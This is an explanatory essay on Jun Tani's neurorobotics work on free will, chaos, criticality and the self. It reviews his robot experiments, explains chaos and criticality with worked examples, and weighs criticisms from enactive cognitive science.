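# Jun Tani on free will, spontaneity and criticality in robot minds

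## What does Jun Tani claim about free will in robots?

Jun Tani is a Japanese roboticist who builds robots controlled by artificial neural networks and uses them to study what a self, an intention or a free choice might consist of. According to Tani's *Curriculum Vitae*, he spent the 1980s as an engineer at a chemical engineering company, worked at Sony from 1990 to 2001, led a laboratory at Japan's RIKEN Brain Science Institute until 2012, and then held a professorship at KAIST, a technical university in South Korea. He has been a full professor at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST) since 2017. In *Exploring Robotic Minds*, Tani (2016) brought together nearly two decades of this work and argued that consciousness and free will become tractable when we study the conflict between what a mind projects onto the world and what it senses. In July 2024, he gave a keynote on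 the "autonomy of consciousness" at a consciousness-research conference in Tokyo (OIST, 2025).

Tani builds a robot with a deliberately simple artificial brain, lets it learn a task, watches for patterns that nobody programmed, and compares them with what philosophers have written about human experience. Tani (1998), in *An Interpretation of the "Self" From the Dynamical Systems Perspective*, explained why he does not simply design a "conscious robot". Doing so would repeat the habit, criticised by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, of writing about consciousness as though everyone already agreed on what "we" find when we look inward. Tani preferred to set up ordinary processes such as perception, prediction and learning, and see whether anything resembling a self arose from their interaction. He conceded that words like "self", applied to a robot, "can never be more than metaphorical", but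 hoped that close comparison would strengthen the metaphor. A robot can show that a mechanism works, but this does not show that brains use the same mechanism or that the robot feels anything.

### Three claims

Tani makes three claims about free will. He developed them at different times, and each could be true even if the others are false.

Tani claims that a robot's choices can come from chaos in its network. In his later robots, the upper part of the network changes slowly and carries the robot's intention. This slow activity can become chaotic, meaning that it follows fixed rules, with no element of chance, but can't be predicted for more than a short while. As the activity changes, it selects one action after another. Namikawa, Nishimoto and Tani (2011) used a humanoid robot to argue for this in *A Neurodynamic Account of Spontaneous Behaviour*. Their opening example is a man making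 instant coffee, who adds the sugar first on some mornings and the milk first on others. They suggest that chaos in the cortex could produce this kind of variation.

In *Autonomy of 'Self' at Criticality*, Tani (2009) argued that a boundary between an agent and the world appears when the agent's predictions conflict with reality. When everything goes as the agent predicts, it behaves automatically and no boundary appears. In his account, an autonomous self belongs to a condition he calls criticality, in which the system keeps moving between smooth agreement and breakdown.

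In *Cognitive Neurorobotics Study Using Predictive Coding Framework*, Tani suggests that an intention forms and starts to drive the body without the person being aware of it. The person might become conscious of the intention only when it conflicts with what they perceive and they have to revise it. Tani offered this as a speculative explanation of Benjamin Libet's experiments, in which brain activity began before people reported deciding to move.

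The criticality claim is the subject of the 2009 paper and has roots in the work of 1998. Tani developed the other two claims mainly between 2011 and 2017. The periods overlap somewhat, since the 2009 paper already tied self-consciousness to moments of conflict. The later work added an intention that the network had generated for itself beforehand, so awareness could now come after the intention. White and Tani (2017), in *From Biological to Synthetic Neurorobotics Approaches to Understanding the Structure*, still put criticality and the self at the centre of the programme.

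Tani made the chaos and late-awareness claims together in *Hierarchical Predictive Coding in Autonomous AI and Development* (2017), an issue of the CDS Newsletter with a dialogue on his book. He asked there whether robots can attain free will and consciousness. He answered that chaos at the higher levels might explain the unconscious origin of a free choice, and that the effort of reducing the resulting conflict might explain the awareness that comes afterwards. He concluded that robots with minds of this kind "could have subjective experiences, just like us".

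That is much bolder than the metaphors of 1998, and the chaos claim doesn't support it, because a machine could vary its actions chaotically and experience nothing. Two cognitive scientists who replied in the same issue, Giovanni Pezzulo and Martin Butz, raised a more practical worry. They observed that Tani's robots rely either on chance induced by chaotic dynamics or on demonstrations by a teacher, and that a truly autonomous system would also have to balance exploring against exploiting what it already knows. Chaotic dynamics can vary a robot's actions, but they don't give it a reason to pick one option over another.

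### Prediction and its errors

Tani's interest in conflict grew out of a practical problem in robotics. The robots of the 1970s and 1980s planned their actions with a symbolic model of the world and performed poorly whenever the world differed from the model. Tani gave the example of a robot that navigates an office by storing a chain of landmarks (corridor, corner, branch, room entrance). If its sensors detect an entrance where the chain has a corner, the program has no rule to apply, so it halts and the robot is lost. Adding rules for exceptions does not solve the problem, because no logical test can distinguish a passing sensor error from a permanent change in the building.

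From the end of the 1980s, Rodney Brooks and others went the opposite way and connected sensors to motors through reflexes, with no model. A reflex robot cannot get lost in the same way, because it expects nothing. Tani saw this lack of expectations as a shortcoming and compared such robots to steel balls bouncing around in a pinball machine. He wanted a robot that had expectations and, when they were wrong, could keep acting while it dealt with the discrepancy.

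Such a robot needs information to flow in two directions. Intentions and predictions flow top-down towards the senses. Sensation flows bottom-up towards intention, carrying the prediction error, which is the difference between what the network expected to sense and what it sensed. "When the two agree with each other, everything goes smoothly," Tani explains in OIST's *Expectations vs reality*, an article about his laboratory. When they disagree, one has to give way, and in his more recent models a single adjustable number determines which. Two robots that had learned their own movement patterns were set to imitate each other. A robot with a high number continued its own movements and ignored its partner, while one with a low number mostly followed. At suitable values in between, the two robots took turns leading.

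The network that makes the predictions is a recurrent neural network (RNN), meaning its activity feeds back into itself. At each step, every unit multiplies the activity of each unit connected to it by a connection weight, adds up the results, and passes the total through a function that keeps it within bounds. Because the network's previous state is part of its input, the same sensation can lead to different actions. For example, a hand touching a cup will grasp it after reaching out but withdraw after putting the cup down.

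In the networks behind the chaos claim, each unit also has a time constant, written τ, that sets how fast it can change. If u is the unit's internal state and s the weighted sum of its inputs, then

new u = (1 − 1/τ) × old u + (1/τ) × s.

With τ = 2, the unit moves halfway towards s at every step. With τ = 100, it moves a hundredth of the way, so it carries traces of what happened many steps ago. Fast units suit the details of a movement, and slow units suit an intention that must last through several movements.

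Prediction error can change such a network in two ways. During learning, it gradually alters the connection weights, which store what the robot has learned, over many repetitions. During error regression, the process that the late-awareness claim concerns, the weights stay fixed. The error travels back through the last few steps and shifts the network's internal state, including the state that represents the current intention, until that state better accounts for what the robot has just sensed. A robot that expects its partner's arm to go left and sees it go right can therefore switch to another intention it already has without learning anything new.

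### Choosing by chaos

An RNN is a dynamical system: a fixed rule turns its present state into its next one. Many such systems eventually settle into an attractor, a state or pattern that different starting points lead to. The main kinds of attractor can be seen by repeatedly replacing a number x between 0 and 1 with r × x × (1 − x). With r = 2.8, x settles at about 0.643 from almost every starting value, which is a fixed point. With r = 3.2, x ends up alternating between about 0.513 and 0.799, which is a limit cycle.

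With r = 4 they never settle. Starting from 0.2, the rule x → 4x(1 − x) gives 0.64, 0.9216, 0.2890, 0.8219, 0.5854 and so on. Now read each number as a choice, "left" if it is below 0.5 and "right" otherwise. The first ten choices, counting the starting value, are

L R R L R R R L L R.

The list could pass for ten coin tosses. For a typical starting value, left and right come up equally often in the long run, and knowing the past choices doesn't help in guessing the next. But the process involves no chance, so anyone who starts again at exactly 0.2 gets the same list.

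Prediction fails for a different reason. Starting values that are close together move apart by a factor of about two per step, on average, until they are as far apart as the range allows. A difference of one millionth therefore grows to the size of the whole range in about 20 steps, since doubling it 20 times multiplies it by a little over a million. Starting at 0.200001 gives the same first eighteen choices as starting at 0.2, but the nineteenth is "right" instead of "left", and after that neither list helps predict the other. Measuring the starting value to one more decimal place extends the prediction by only three or four steps.

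The Lyapunov exponent measures this separation. It is the average, over many steps, of the natural logarithm of the factor by which nearby states move apart. For this rule, it equals the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. A negative exponent means that small differences shrink, as they do near a fixed point. A network with many units has one exponent for each independent direction in which its state can vary. Researchers call the network chaotic if its largest exponent is positive and its activity stays within bounds.

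Namikawa and colleagues call this sort of behaviour "pseudo-stochastic", meaning that it looks random once an observer sorts a continuous, rule-governed movement into labelled actions. Reading x as "left" or "right" is a simple case of such sorting. Chaos can make a choice unpredictable to any real observer, and possibly to the chooser, but the choice is still fully determined.

The toy rule makes a fresh choice at every tick, whereas an animal keeps doing one thing for a while and then changes to another. Chaotic itinerancy is chaotic wandering with that rhythm, in which a system stays near one pattern, leaves it without any outside push and moves to the next. In *Chaotic itinerancy within the coupled dynamics between a physical body* (2017), Park, Mori and colleagues simulated a snake-like robot to study how such transitions can arise from a brain and a body acting on each other. In Tani's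 robots the patterns are behaviour primitives, short reusable movements such as reaching for an object or lifting it, and their order is chaotic.

### Criticality is something else

Criticality is a term from physics for the state of a system at the boundary between two regimes, where a small disturbance can have effects of any size. In a network of cells, for example, the effect of one spontaneous firing depends on how many others each active cell sets off on average. If that number is 0.5, one firing leads to an average of two firings in total, counting itself, before the activity dies away. At 0.9 the average total is ten, and at 0.99 it is a hundred. Above 1, a single firing can grow without limit. At exactly 1, most cascades are still small, but a few are enormous, and there is no typical size.

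Neither chaos nor criticality implies the other, as two more rules of arithmetic show. The rule x → 3x(1 − x) is critical in the sense that it lies exactly on the boundary between two regimes, settling to one value and alternating between two. But it is not chaotic. Its Lyapunov exponent is zero, and different starting points converge very slowly to the same value. The second rule is to double a number between 0 and 1, drop whatever is before the decimal point, and repeat. This is chaotic, and it stays chaotic if the multiplier is 1.9 or 2.1 instead of 2, so it is not near a boundary between order and chaos.

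Chaos and criticality are easy to confuse in Tani's work. His early navigating robot showed chaotic dynamics while its predictions were failing, and some theorists he draws on speak of the "edge of chaos", the boundary between order and chaos, where a system would be critical by definition. Tani also uses "criticality" more loosely than physicists do. In his 2009 paper it can mean an adequate balance between the predictable and the unpredictable, for instance in the middle of a game between a person and a robot, when the person has learned some of the robot's habits but not all of them. That description includes no measured boundary between order and chaos. A positive Lyapunov exponent in one of his networks is therefore evidence only for the claim about chaos, and the idea that selves arise at criticality needs separate evidence.

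## Why did Tani's 2009 paper place the autonomous self at criticality?

Tani compared reflex-driven robots to pinballs, partly to complain that they become boring. A robot that follows visitors around or stops to say hello can seem at first to have a self, but people get used to its reflexes and lose interest. Tani doubted that cleverer conversation or more skilful movement would help. He thought these robots lacked "subjectivity", a view of the world built from their own experience, and he looked for a self in robots whose expectations keep falling in and out of agreement with what they sense. He reviewed three experiments and matched each to a different kind of self.

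### The robot that grew too confident

The philosopher Shaun Gallagher uses the term "minimal self" for the momentary sense of being the one having an experience, without any life story. Tani looked for it in a wheeled robot with a camera on a rotating head. The robot circled a walled workspace with five landmarks (two coloured objects and three corners), while a recurrent network learned to predict which landmark would come next and where. After every 15 landmarks the robot stopped to "sleep", and the network trained on the landmarks from that stretch, mixed with its own rehearsal of older memories. Each of the three runs covered 105 landmarks, or about 21 laps.

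The robot could not steer while its camera was searching for or examining an object. Tani, who first reported the experiment in 1998, programmed it to divide its attention according to how well it had been predicting. When its predictions were good, they had more influence on what it perceived, and it had less time to recognise each landmark. When they were poor, it relied on the camera and looked for longer.

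The robot switched between steady and unsteady phases even though nothing in the workspace had changed. In the steady phase, the network's activity repeated every five steps, one for each landmark, and the robot drove smoothly. In the unsteady phase, the activity stopped repeating, predictions failed and the robot took a winding path. Tani found a Lyapunov exponent of 0.0011 in one run, which is barely chaotic, and 0.14 in another.

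Tani explained the breakdowns by a rigidity that grows with success:

1. The robot predicts well, so it spends less time on each landmark and has to turn its camera at just the right moment.
2. It now drives almost exactly the same path on every lap.
3. The network trains on nearly identical sequences, and its expectation of each landmark becomes narrow, with no allowance for variation.
4. A slight disturbance, such as a small drift in steering, is then enough to make the robot miss a landmark or mistake it for another.
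5. The prediction error jumps. The robot looks for longer, steers less steadily and misses more landmarks, and at its next sleep the network learns from this disordered stretch.

Tani originally described shifting dynamics in an unchanging workspace for only two of the three runs, a detail he left out when he retold the experiment in 2009. In the third run, the prediction errors fell to a minimum. That robot became chaotic after Tani added a sharp corner to the workspace, then settled into a six-step cycle after about another hundred landmarks.

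### The sand pile

Tani compared the robot to a sand pile. In 1987 the physicist Per Bak and two colleagues simulated dropping grains onto a pile one at a time. The slopes steepen until a single grain can set off an avalanche of almost any size. Avalanches flatten the slopes and new grains steepen them again, so the pile keeps returning to this critical state without anyone adjusting it. Physicists call this self-organised criticality. Its usual sign is a power law, in which avalanches ten times as large are rarer by the same factor at every size.

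In the sandpile comparison, the robot's growing strictness is the steepening slope, a minor disturbance is the last grain, and the breakdown is the avalanche. As evidence, Tani counted the landmarks between successive peaks in prediction error above 0.5. Most of these intervals were short and a few were very long, roughly following a power law. He conceded that confirming self-organised criticality might require a larger data set.

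The evidence is weaker than that concession suggests. Each of the three runs had 105 landmarks, so no interval could be longer than that. The total of 315 landmarks is too few to tell a power law from other long-tailed distributions. Tani also measured the waiting times between avalanches, whereas Bak's power law describes their sizes.

Ordinary learning could produce a similar tail. If an untrained network fails at random at one landmark in two, and a trained one at one in fifty, the early laps supply many intervals of one, two or three landmarks, and the later laps supply a few of fifty or more. Pooling them gives a long tail even though nothing is near a critical point. This is a real possibility here because errors were high at the start of all three runs.

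In 1998, Tani had also given a different explanation for the changing dynamics. A short sequence can fit several rules. Given "a b c a d c a b c", a network could learn the cycle "a b c" and ignore the d, or learn all nine letters as one long cycle. It could also learn that a leads unpredictably to b or d, with chaos inside the network producing the apparent randomness. The rule it learns is somewhat arbitrary, so its dynamics can change from one sleep to the next without any build-up towards a critical slope.

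### A robot with a "will"

Tani studied the "social self" with a humanoid robot made by Sony. It learned four repeating arm movements by tracking coloured balls in an experimenter's hands. Its network had four extra units, called parametric biases, whose values determined which movement the network produced. During play, error regression adjusted these values until the robot's predictions matched the movements of the experimenter's hands. When the experimenter switched from one learned movement to another, the robot switched too.

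Five people who did not know the movements then each had an hour to find as many as they could perform in time with the robot. Following the robot seldom worked, because their unpredictable hand movements kept shifting its dials. Insisting on their own movement also failed, unless the robot had learned it. They ended up taking turns with the robot, following it when it seemed close to what they were doing and starting something new when the two could not synchronise.

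At first, the person's and the robot's movements rarely matched. In the middle period, they repeatedly fell in and out of sync, and by the end, people could make the robot change movements as they liked. Most of the participants told Tani that during the middle period the robot had occasionally seemed to have its own "will". He concluded that someone we can predict accurately may feel like part of ourselves, and that we recognise another self in what we fail to predict.

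This claim is interesting as an account of people, but it reveals little about the robot. The network's weights stayed fixed for the whole hour while the person learned more. If the robot had a self only in the middle period, it gained and lost that self because the person was learning. Tani also does not describe a comparison with a robot that switched movements at random, which might have seemed just as wilful.

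### A change of plan

Tani calls a self "self-referential" when it can treat its own experience as an object. He studied this with a robot arm that learned seven sequences composed of seven behaviour primitives, such as approaching an object, pushing it or tracing a C in the air. The boundaries between primitives weren't marked, so the lower part of the network had to find them. It could do this because what came next was sometimes unpredictable. After approaching the object, for example, the arm might push it or return home. The resulting error shifted the network to a new setting, and a higher network learned the order of the settings. This divided continuous movement into units that the robot could recombine.

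The higher network then learned two tasks. If the object was in the centre, the arm repeatedly approached it and returned home. If the object was on the left, the arm moved to the centre, traced a C and returned home. In the middle of the first task, the experimenter moved the object to the left.

The higher network kept projecting the old plan while the camera's input favoured the new one. For a time, the robot's plan switched between the two tasks about once a second, and its estimate of what it had just been doing also fluctuated. In the run that Tani plotted, the new task began after 20 steps. Over five repetitions with the same settings, the transition took from 10 to more than 30 steps, and once the arm knocked the object off the table, ending the experiment. Tani attributed this variety to a loop in which a confused plan produces odd movements, and the robot's attempt to interpret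 them confuses the plan further.

A number called k sets how much weight the plan gets relative to the senses. The varied behaviour appeared only within a limited range of k, and the experimenter had to choose the value, whereas a sand pile reaches its critical slope by itself.

### One word for three conditions

Tani's "criticality" therefore refers to three different things: a build-up towards sudden breakdown in the wheeled robot, a stage in human learning in the imitation game, and a range of settings in the arm. Only the wheeled robot resembles a sand pile, and it is the only case for which he plotted a distribution. White and Tani nevertheless wrote in 2017 that all three selves share a condition of "self-organized criticality".

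In *Exploring Criticality as a Generic Adaptive Mechanism*, Aguilera and Bedia (2018) simulated 20 cars, each too weak to climb a hill without first rocking back and forth. They trained each car's small network to raise its heat capacity, a quantity from physics that peaks near a critical point. They then checked that the trained networks were near a transition and found that the cars' behaviour also changed there. Tani reported no such measure for his robots. Aguilera and Bedia called the link between self-organised criticality and self-generated behaviour "highly speculative", referring to research of this kind in general.

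They also point to statistical models that place networks of neurons near a critical point. These models offer Tani little support, because similar ones place flocks of birds there too, and Tani lists earthquakes and stock markets among the systems that organise themselves in this way. None of these has a self in his sense, so criticality could at most be one ingredient, alongside a conflict between expectation and sensation. His experiments don't separate the two. A useful test would compare robots that make equally large errors, some near a measured critical point and some far from it.

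### From an error to a self

The case for calling this a self comes from phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that describes experience as people live through it. Tani relied most on Martin Heidegger's example of a carpenter. While the hammering goes well, the carpenter and hammer work as a unity. When something goes wrong, the carpenter notices the hammer as a separate thing and also becomes conscious of himself. Tani likened the robot's steady phase to smooth hammering and its unsteady phase to the breakdown, and he located the robot's "self-consciousness" in the unsteady phase.

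Tani found the same alternation in William James, who wrote that the stream of consciousness, like a bird's life, consists of flights and perchings. Tani matched the perchings to the steady phase and the flights to the unsteady one. The match is loose, because James thought that we can hold the perchings in mind but that the flights tend to escape us when we try to examine them.

Tani took a more specific comparison from Edmund Husserl. Someone who hears the notes Do, Mi, So still has an impression of Do while hearing Mi, and already expects So, so the experienced "now" has some duration. Tani proposed that this "now" ends where prediction fails. The listener hears Do Mi So as a unit but cannot predict from it that Re Fa La will follow, so a boundary falls between the two phrases. Experience divided by such boundaries can be recalled as a list of events and rearranged in imagination, but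 what was unique about the original is lost. The robot arm gives this idea some support, since its network placed most of its boundaries where one primitive changed to another, though it broke some primitives into fragments.

Tani's last comparison is with Heidegger, who thought that people mostly live "inauthentically", absorbed in everyday business and idle talk. Heidegger argued that facing the possibility of their own death makes people look ahead to what they could still be and back at what they have been. Tani's robots also predict the future while revising their estimate of the recent past, and he suggested that their being might be "authentic". He meant this only as a metaphor and called the discussion purely speculative, since death means nothing to a robot.

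All these comparisons depend on interpreting the prediction error measured in the experiments as a sign of self-consciousness. Tani links the two because he thinks a conflict draws the system's attention, as a faulty hammer draws the carpenter's. But attention to a problem need not be attention to oneself. A sudden bang in the street causes a large prediction error, and it turns our attention to the street. People also think about themselves when nothing has gone wrong.

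In *Cognitive neurorobotics and self in the shared world*, Tani and White (2020) gave a narrower account that better explains the example of the bang. They proposed that a minimal self is already present, but unnoticed, while everything goes well. The agent becomes conscious of it when an action stops producing the expected results and the agent has to work to revise its intention. That effort reveals a gap between what the agent's routines can do and what the situation requires. The example of the quiet evening is still a problem for this account, and the link between effort and awareness remains an interpretation.

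### Nothing at stake

A more basic objection comes from enactive cognitive science, which holds that minds grow out of how living things keep themselves alive. Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007), in *How (not) to model autonomous behaviour*, describe autonomous systems as the result of processes that sustain their own identity under precarious conditions. A bacterium fits this description because it has to keep rebuilding itself and dies if it fails to find food, so sugar matters to it.

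Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, argued that sensors and motors alone cannot make anything matter to a robot. They also required "constitutive autonomy", which means that the system's own activity must produce and maintain it as a distinct thing, and "adaptivity", the ability to regulate its dealings with the world according to what keeps it viable. Their article criticized embodied robotics as a whole and appeared some months before Tani's, but the criticism also applies to his robots. The wheeled robot remains the same machine whether or not it finds the next landmark, and the arm came to no harm when it knocked its object off the table and spoiled the trial.

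In *Defining Agency*, published in the same journal issue as Tani's paper, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) wrote that a loose or metaphorical concept of agency had been useful but that it was time for a deeper one. Tani cited them for the idea that an agent draws its own boundary through its interactions. *Defining Agency* also requires an agent to regulate its coupling with the environment and to help sustain itself by doing so. Tani's wheeled robot regulates its coupling, for instance by looking for longer when its predictions fail, but this does not help sustain it.

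The definition is not restricted to living organisms, so a robot could meet it in principle. *The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) discusses one way to do this, which is to build agents whose patterns of sensing and moving sustain themselves and so give rise to norms and values. The robot would then have a habit to lose. The five-landmark routine comes fairly close, since driving the same path trains the network to keep driving it. But the training rule can install a new routine just as well as it can preserve the old one, so it's hard to see why the robot should care which it has.

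### How Tani and White defended the idea

In 2017, White and Tani addressed a puzzle related to this objection, though not the objection itself. It concerned the free energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's proposal that organisms perceive and act to keep surprise low. If organisms did only that, they might do best to sit in a dark room where nothing happens. White and Tani argued that reducing error cannot by itself explain a self, because a system that did nothing else would settle into equilibrium, and perfect agreement with the world would be "consciousness of nothing at all". In their view, a self needs agreement that keeps breaking down and re-forming as the agent and the world act on each other.

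They then set out three conditions for what they called "formal consciousness". A system must reconcile its intentions with what it perceives while moving between stable and unstable states. It must develop a "private language" of internal states that it can translate into common terms. And it must share a world of objects with others, which makes the translation possible. They counted Tani's robots as examples.

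Someone could accept all three conditions and still doubt that the robots experience anything. White and Tani reject the Turing test and self-reports as proof of consciousness, and warn that a "zombie" with no inner life could match a conscious being's behaviour or brain activity. They don't explain why a zombie could not also meet their own conditions. They also concede that criticality in the robots arises only at the moment of instability and affects only part of the system, whereas a person in crisis may question their whole life.

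By 2020, the explanation of the switching had changed. In Tani and White's account of the minimal self, reducing error pulls the robot towards a routine, while friction, noise and the limits of its training push it out again. Its routines are therefore only marginally stable, and it wanders from one to another, a process called chaotic itinerancy. Tani and White attribute the unpredictability to chaos and see no need for the quantum effects that Tom Froese and Shigeru Taguchi had proposed in 2019.

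This version is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on power laws or the sandpile model. It also makes criticality less important to the argument, since a robot can drift between marginally stable routines whether or not it is critical in the physicist's sense. The enactive objection still applies, because a robot has no reason to protect a routine just because it keeps breaking down.

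## Can a deterministic network choose its actions spontaneously?

In the mid-2000s, a small Sony humanoid called QRIO learned two games with a ball on a tilted table. In one, it batted the ball from side to side, and in the other, it lifted the ball with both hands and let it drop. In *脳型ロボット研究に基づく意識及び自由意志の統合的な理解*, a talk on consciousness and free will in brain-like robots, Tani (2017) described watching it play for long stretches. It sometimes kept to one game for more than five minutes and sometimes switched after a few tens of seconds. Tani asked whether the robot itself or just noise was changing the game.

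In *Dynamic and interactive generation of object handling behaviors* (2006), Ito, Noda and colleagues guided the robot's arms through six examples of each game, but never through a change from one to the other. The robot's network had two parametric biases, adjustable values like those that selected movements in the imitation game. The robot rolled the ball when both values were near 0.99, and lifted it when the first was about 0.59. Error regression kept adjusting the values to fit what the robot had sensed over the last 30 steps, or one and a half seconds. In the switch that Ito and colleagues recorded, a person stopped the ball in front of the robot at around step 200. The predictions for rolling began to fail, one of the values fell, and from about step 340 the robot was lifting the ball. Tani added in the talk that nobody has to intervene, because a ball that bounces further than expected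 can have the same effect.

A second experiment showed that such a disturbance doesn't always work. While the robot reached for one block, a person pulled its arm towards another. The robot changed its target all three times the person pulled while its hand was far from the block, but none of the six times its hand was halfway there or close. Ito and colleagues also falsified the robot's readings of its own joint angles for 15 steps. An error of 5% at the start ruined the action, but the robot coped with an error of 15% when its hand was near the block.

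So the answer to Tani's question is a bit of both. A stray bounce could start a change of game, but whether the change succeeded depended on the state of the network. This robot changed games only when something disturbed it. To start a change unprompted, it would need its own source of variation.

### Learning from random choices

Namikawa, Nishimoto and Tani looked for such a source in the experiment they published in 2011. An assistant held the hands of a small humanoid and guided them to grasp a block, move it and let go. The block could be in the centre, 6 cm to the left or 6 cm to the right. The assistant chose each new position at random from the two free ones, with equal probability. The robot recorded its joint angles and the position of the block in 24 training sequences of 20 moves each. The recordings did not mark where one move ended and the next began.

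The robot's network was a version of Tani's multiple-timescale RNN (MTRNN), which combines units with different time constants τ. Suppose a unit's internal state u starts at 0, and its total input jumps to 1 and stays there. After five steps, u has reached 0.97 if τ is 2, but 0.23 if τ is 20 and 0.05 if τ is 100. The slowest unit takes 69 steps to get halfway, so brief changes in input barely affect it.

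The bottom level of the network had 16 fast modules (τ = 2), which produced stretches of movement such as reaching for the block or picking it up. A middle level (τ = 20) determined which module was in control. The top level connected only to the middle one, and Namikawa and colleagues tried it with τ at 20, 50 and 100. Training adjusted the connection weights and found a separate starting state for each training sequence. That starting state serves as the robot's intention, because the network replays the sequence when started from it.

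The trained networks reproduced the assistant's probabilities, and networks trained on unequal probabilities reproduced those too. The networks also combined moves in orders that the assistant had never shown. The training data contained fewer than 300 of the 1,536 possible series of ten positions, so most of them were new to the networks.

With the slowest top level, the robot could also repeat what it had been taught. When started from the state for a training sequence, it followed that sequence for 7.3 moves on average. A robot that chose each move by coin toss would match only one move on average before its first mismatch.

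### Where the chaos was

To find out what produced the variety, Namikawa and colleagues let the networks run on their own predictions instead of real sensations and measured the largest Lyapunov exponent. They did this for 100 networks at each setting of the top level and tested 40 per setting on the robot.

| τ of the top level | Average success in moving the block without dropping it | Whole network chaotic | Middle level chaotic | Top level chaotic |
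|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 51% | 82% | 32% | 5% |
| 50 | 75% | 97% | 0% | 57% |
| 100 | 78% | 99% | 0% | 94% |

Most networks were chaotic at every setting, so the robot didn't need a slow top level to vary its moves, but the slow level helped it carry them out. Most of the improvement came between settings of 20 and 50, when chaos disappeared from the middle level while the top level was chaotic in only 57 of 100 networks. This suggests that keeping chaos out of movement control matters more for steady movement than having chaos at the top level.

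The chaos was also very weak. With τ at 100, the average exponent for the whole network was about 0.0025 per step, so small differences took about 280 steps to double. This helps explain how the robot could follow a learned sequence for several moves before it strayed.

Namikawa and colleagues then removed the top level from networks that had never dropped the block. When that level had been slow (τ = 100), the network could still produce each single move but was much worse at combining them. When τ had been 20 or 50, removing the level also impaired the single moves. In the slow networks, therefore, the order of the moves depended on the top level and their execution on the levels below.

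Chaos did not always develop, and it was less likely with shorter training sequences. A network without chaos had memorised its training sequences, and its top level often settled into a fixed point soon after the taught sequence ended.

### Chaos or dice?

A program that tossed a coin for each move would also have matched the assistant's probabilities. Namikawa and colleagues preferred chaos mainly because it lets the same network both follow a plan and vary its moves. The network repeats a particular sequence when it starts from a learned state, as an agent acting on a plan should, but switches between moves with the learned probabilities when it starts from an arbitrary state. A Markov chain, the usual alternative, picks each move by chance, with probabilities that depend on the current situation. It would need a separate record of a fixed plan to carry one out as well.

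Namikawa and colleagues found some support for the idea of starting states in earlier recordings from monkeys. Jun Tanji and Keisetsu Shima had recorded cells in motor areas that fired just before the animal performed a particular sequence of movements. These cells might set the starting state. Namikawa and colleagues proposed recording many cells at once while an animal acts spontaneously, as a more direct test.

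The argument from two jobs is weakened by the fact that a computer's random-number generator can do both too. The generator is normally a deterministic rule. If you restart it from the same number, called a seed, you get the same list again, and a new seed gives a new list. A program could store a seed for each plan and repeat the plan for any number of moves, whereas the robot managed about seven. The network has one advantage: training can work backwards from a demonstrated sequence to a suitable starting state. With a generator, you would have to try one seed after another.

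The experiment also doesn't show how much noise contributed to the real robot's choices. Cameras and motors are never perfectly accurate, and a chaotic network amplifies small disturbances, so both noise and chaos probably influenced each choice at the workbench. The runs without a body show that chaos is enough to produce the variety. Namikawa and colleagues report no comparison with a non-chaotic network that receives a little noise, so it is unclear whether chaos is also necessary.

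### The assistant's coin tosses

A more awkward problem with calling the robot's choices "spontaneous" is that the randomness came from the assistant. The network learned to predict the next movement, but at each choice point it had nothing to predict it from. Given enough examples, it developed chaos that imitated the assistant's choices. If the assistant had always moved the block in the same order, nothing in the training would have led the robot to vary its movements.

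Namikawa and colleagues could reply that people and animals also learn varied behavior from others. They cite observations of young mountain gorillas, which take a few years to learn from their mothers how to process food. The order of the steps varies, and the young gorillas' sequences come to resemble their mothers'. Jazz musicians likewise spend years learning phrases before they combine them freely. I think this reply answers the charge of mere copying, since the robot produced new sequences that nobody chose for it.

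The comparison with jazz also shows that the robot lacks a basis for choosing. A musician picks a phrase that suits what the rest of the band is playing, whereas the robot moved the block left or right when neither position was better.

Inoue, Nakajima and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Designing spontaneous behavioral switching via chaotic itinerancy*, gave chaos a larger role. They argued that it makes an agent independent of its designer, because the designer can't predict or fully control what a chaotic agent will do. But a roulette wheel is also unpredictable, and it isn't independent in any meaningful sense. Their own work also shows that a designer can still determine much of a chaotic agent's behaviour.

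They also had practical complaints about the way Namikawa and Tani trained their networks. Sending errors back through long sequences is unstable and takes many rounds of training. The method also needs a hierarchy, with a separate module for each basic movement, which makes it hard to extend to many movements.

Their alternative begins with a large random network that is already chaotic:

1. They adjust some of its connections so that each of several input symbols sets off a reproducible stretch of activity, and train a simple output layer to turn this activity into a movement pattern.
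2. They add a feedback loop that reads the network's activity and selects the next symbol, so that the network can run through a fixed cycle such as A-B-C-B by itself.
3. They retrain only this feedback loop on randomly ordered symbols, and the network begins to switch unpredictably.

In a simulation with 1,500 units, the network was not chaotic when it followed a fixed cycle. After the third step it was weakly chaotic, with an exponent of about 0.002, close to that of Tani's robot. The researchers could therefore produce the "spontaneity" by changing the examples.

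This method also has limits, since the errors grew when the network had to learn more or longer patterns. If the switches came too close together, the network fell into a regular cycle, and if they were too far apart, training became unstable. Small differences need time to grow before the next choice can vary, but the network's activity must stay similar enough from one occasion to the next for it to switch at the right time.

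### Putting chance back in

Tani's group used noise as well as chaos. Six months before the block experiment appeared, *Cooperation of Deterministic Dynamics and Random Noise* (Yamashita, Okumura et al., 2011), which Tani co-authored, presented a model of birdsong that relied on noise. The Bengalese finch's songs branch, so the same syllable can lead to different continuations. An RNN with 35 units learned these songs from recordings, but without noise it produced only one song, following the most frequent branch at every fork. With the right amount of noise, it branched about as often as the real birds.

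Yamashita and colleagues knew that different starting states could also have produced different songs, but they rejected this option because they thought it plausible that a bird hasn't settled its path through the song before it starts to sing. Similarly, the man making coffee may not have decided between milk and sugar when he boils the water.

They also used a drug to silence a small brain region called the NIf in five real finches. The model treats this region as a source of both noise and auditory feedback. As the drug wore off, the birds' songs were at first less varied than normal, then more varied, and finally normal again. The model followed the same course in three of five simulated birds when noise and feedback recovered at the same rate, and in all five when noise recovered faster. This supports a role for noise-like activity, but it doesn't prove that the activity is random.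 Yamashita and colleagues suggest that it could arise from the interaction of excitation and inhibition among neurons, which might be deterministic.

A later model made the choice between chaos and chance adjustable. Ahmadi and Tani (2018), in *A Novel Predictive-Coding-Inspired Variational RNN Model for Online Prediction and Recognition*, began by criticising the group's older networks. These could make only deterministic predictions, which limited their use in a world full of uncertainty. The new network, called PV-RNN, contains some units whose values involve chance. For each of them, it computes a mean μ and a spread σ, and then draws the value

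z = μ + σ × ε,

where ε is a random number from a bell curve centred on zero. The network can thus learn when to be definite and when to leave room for chance.

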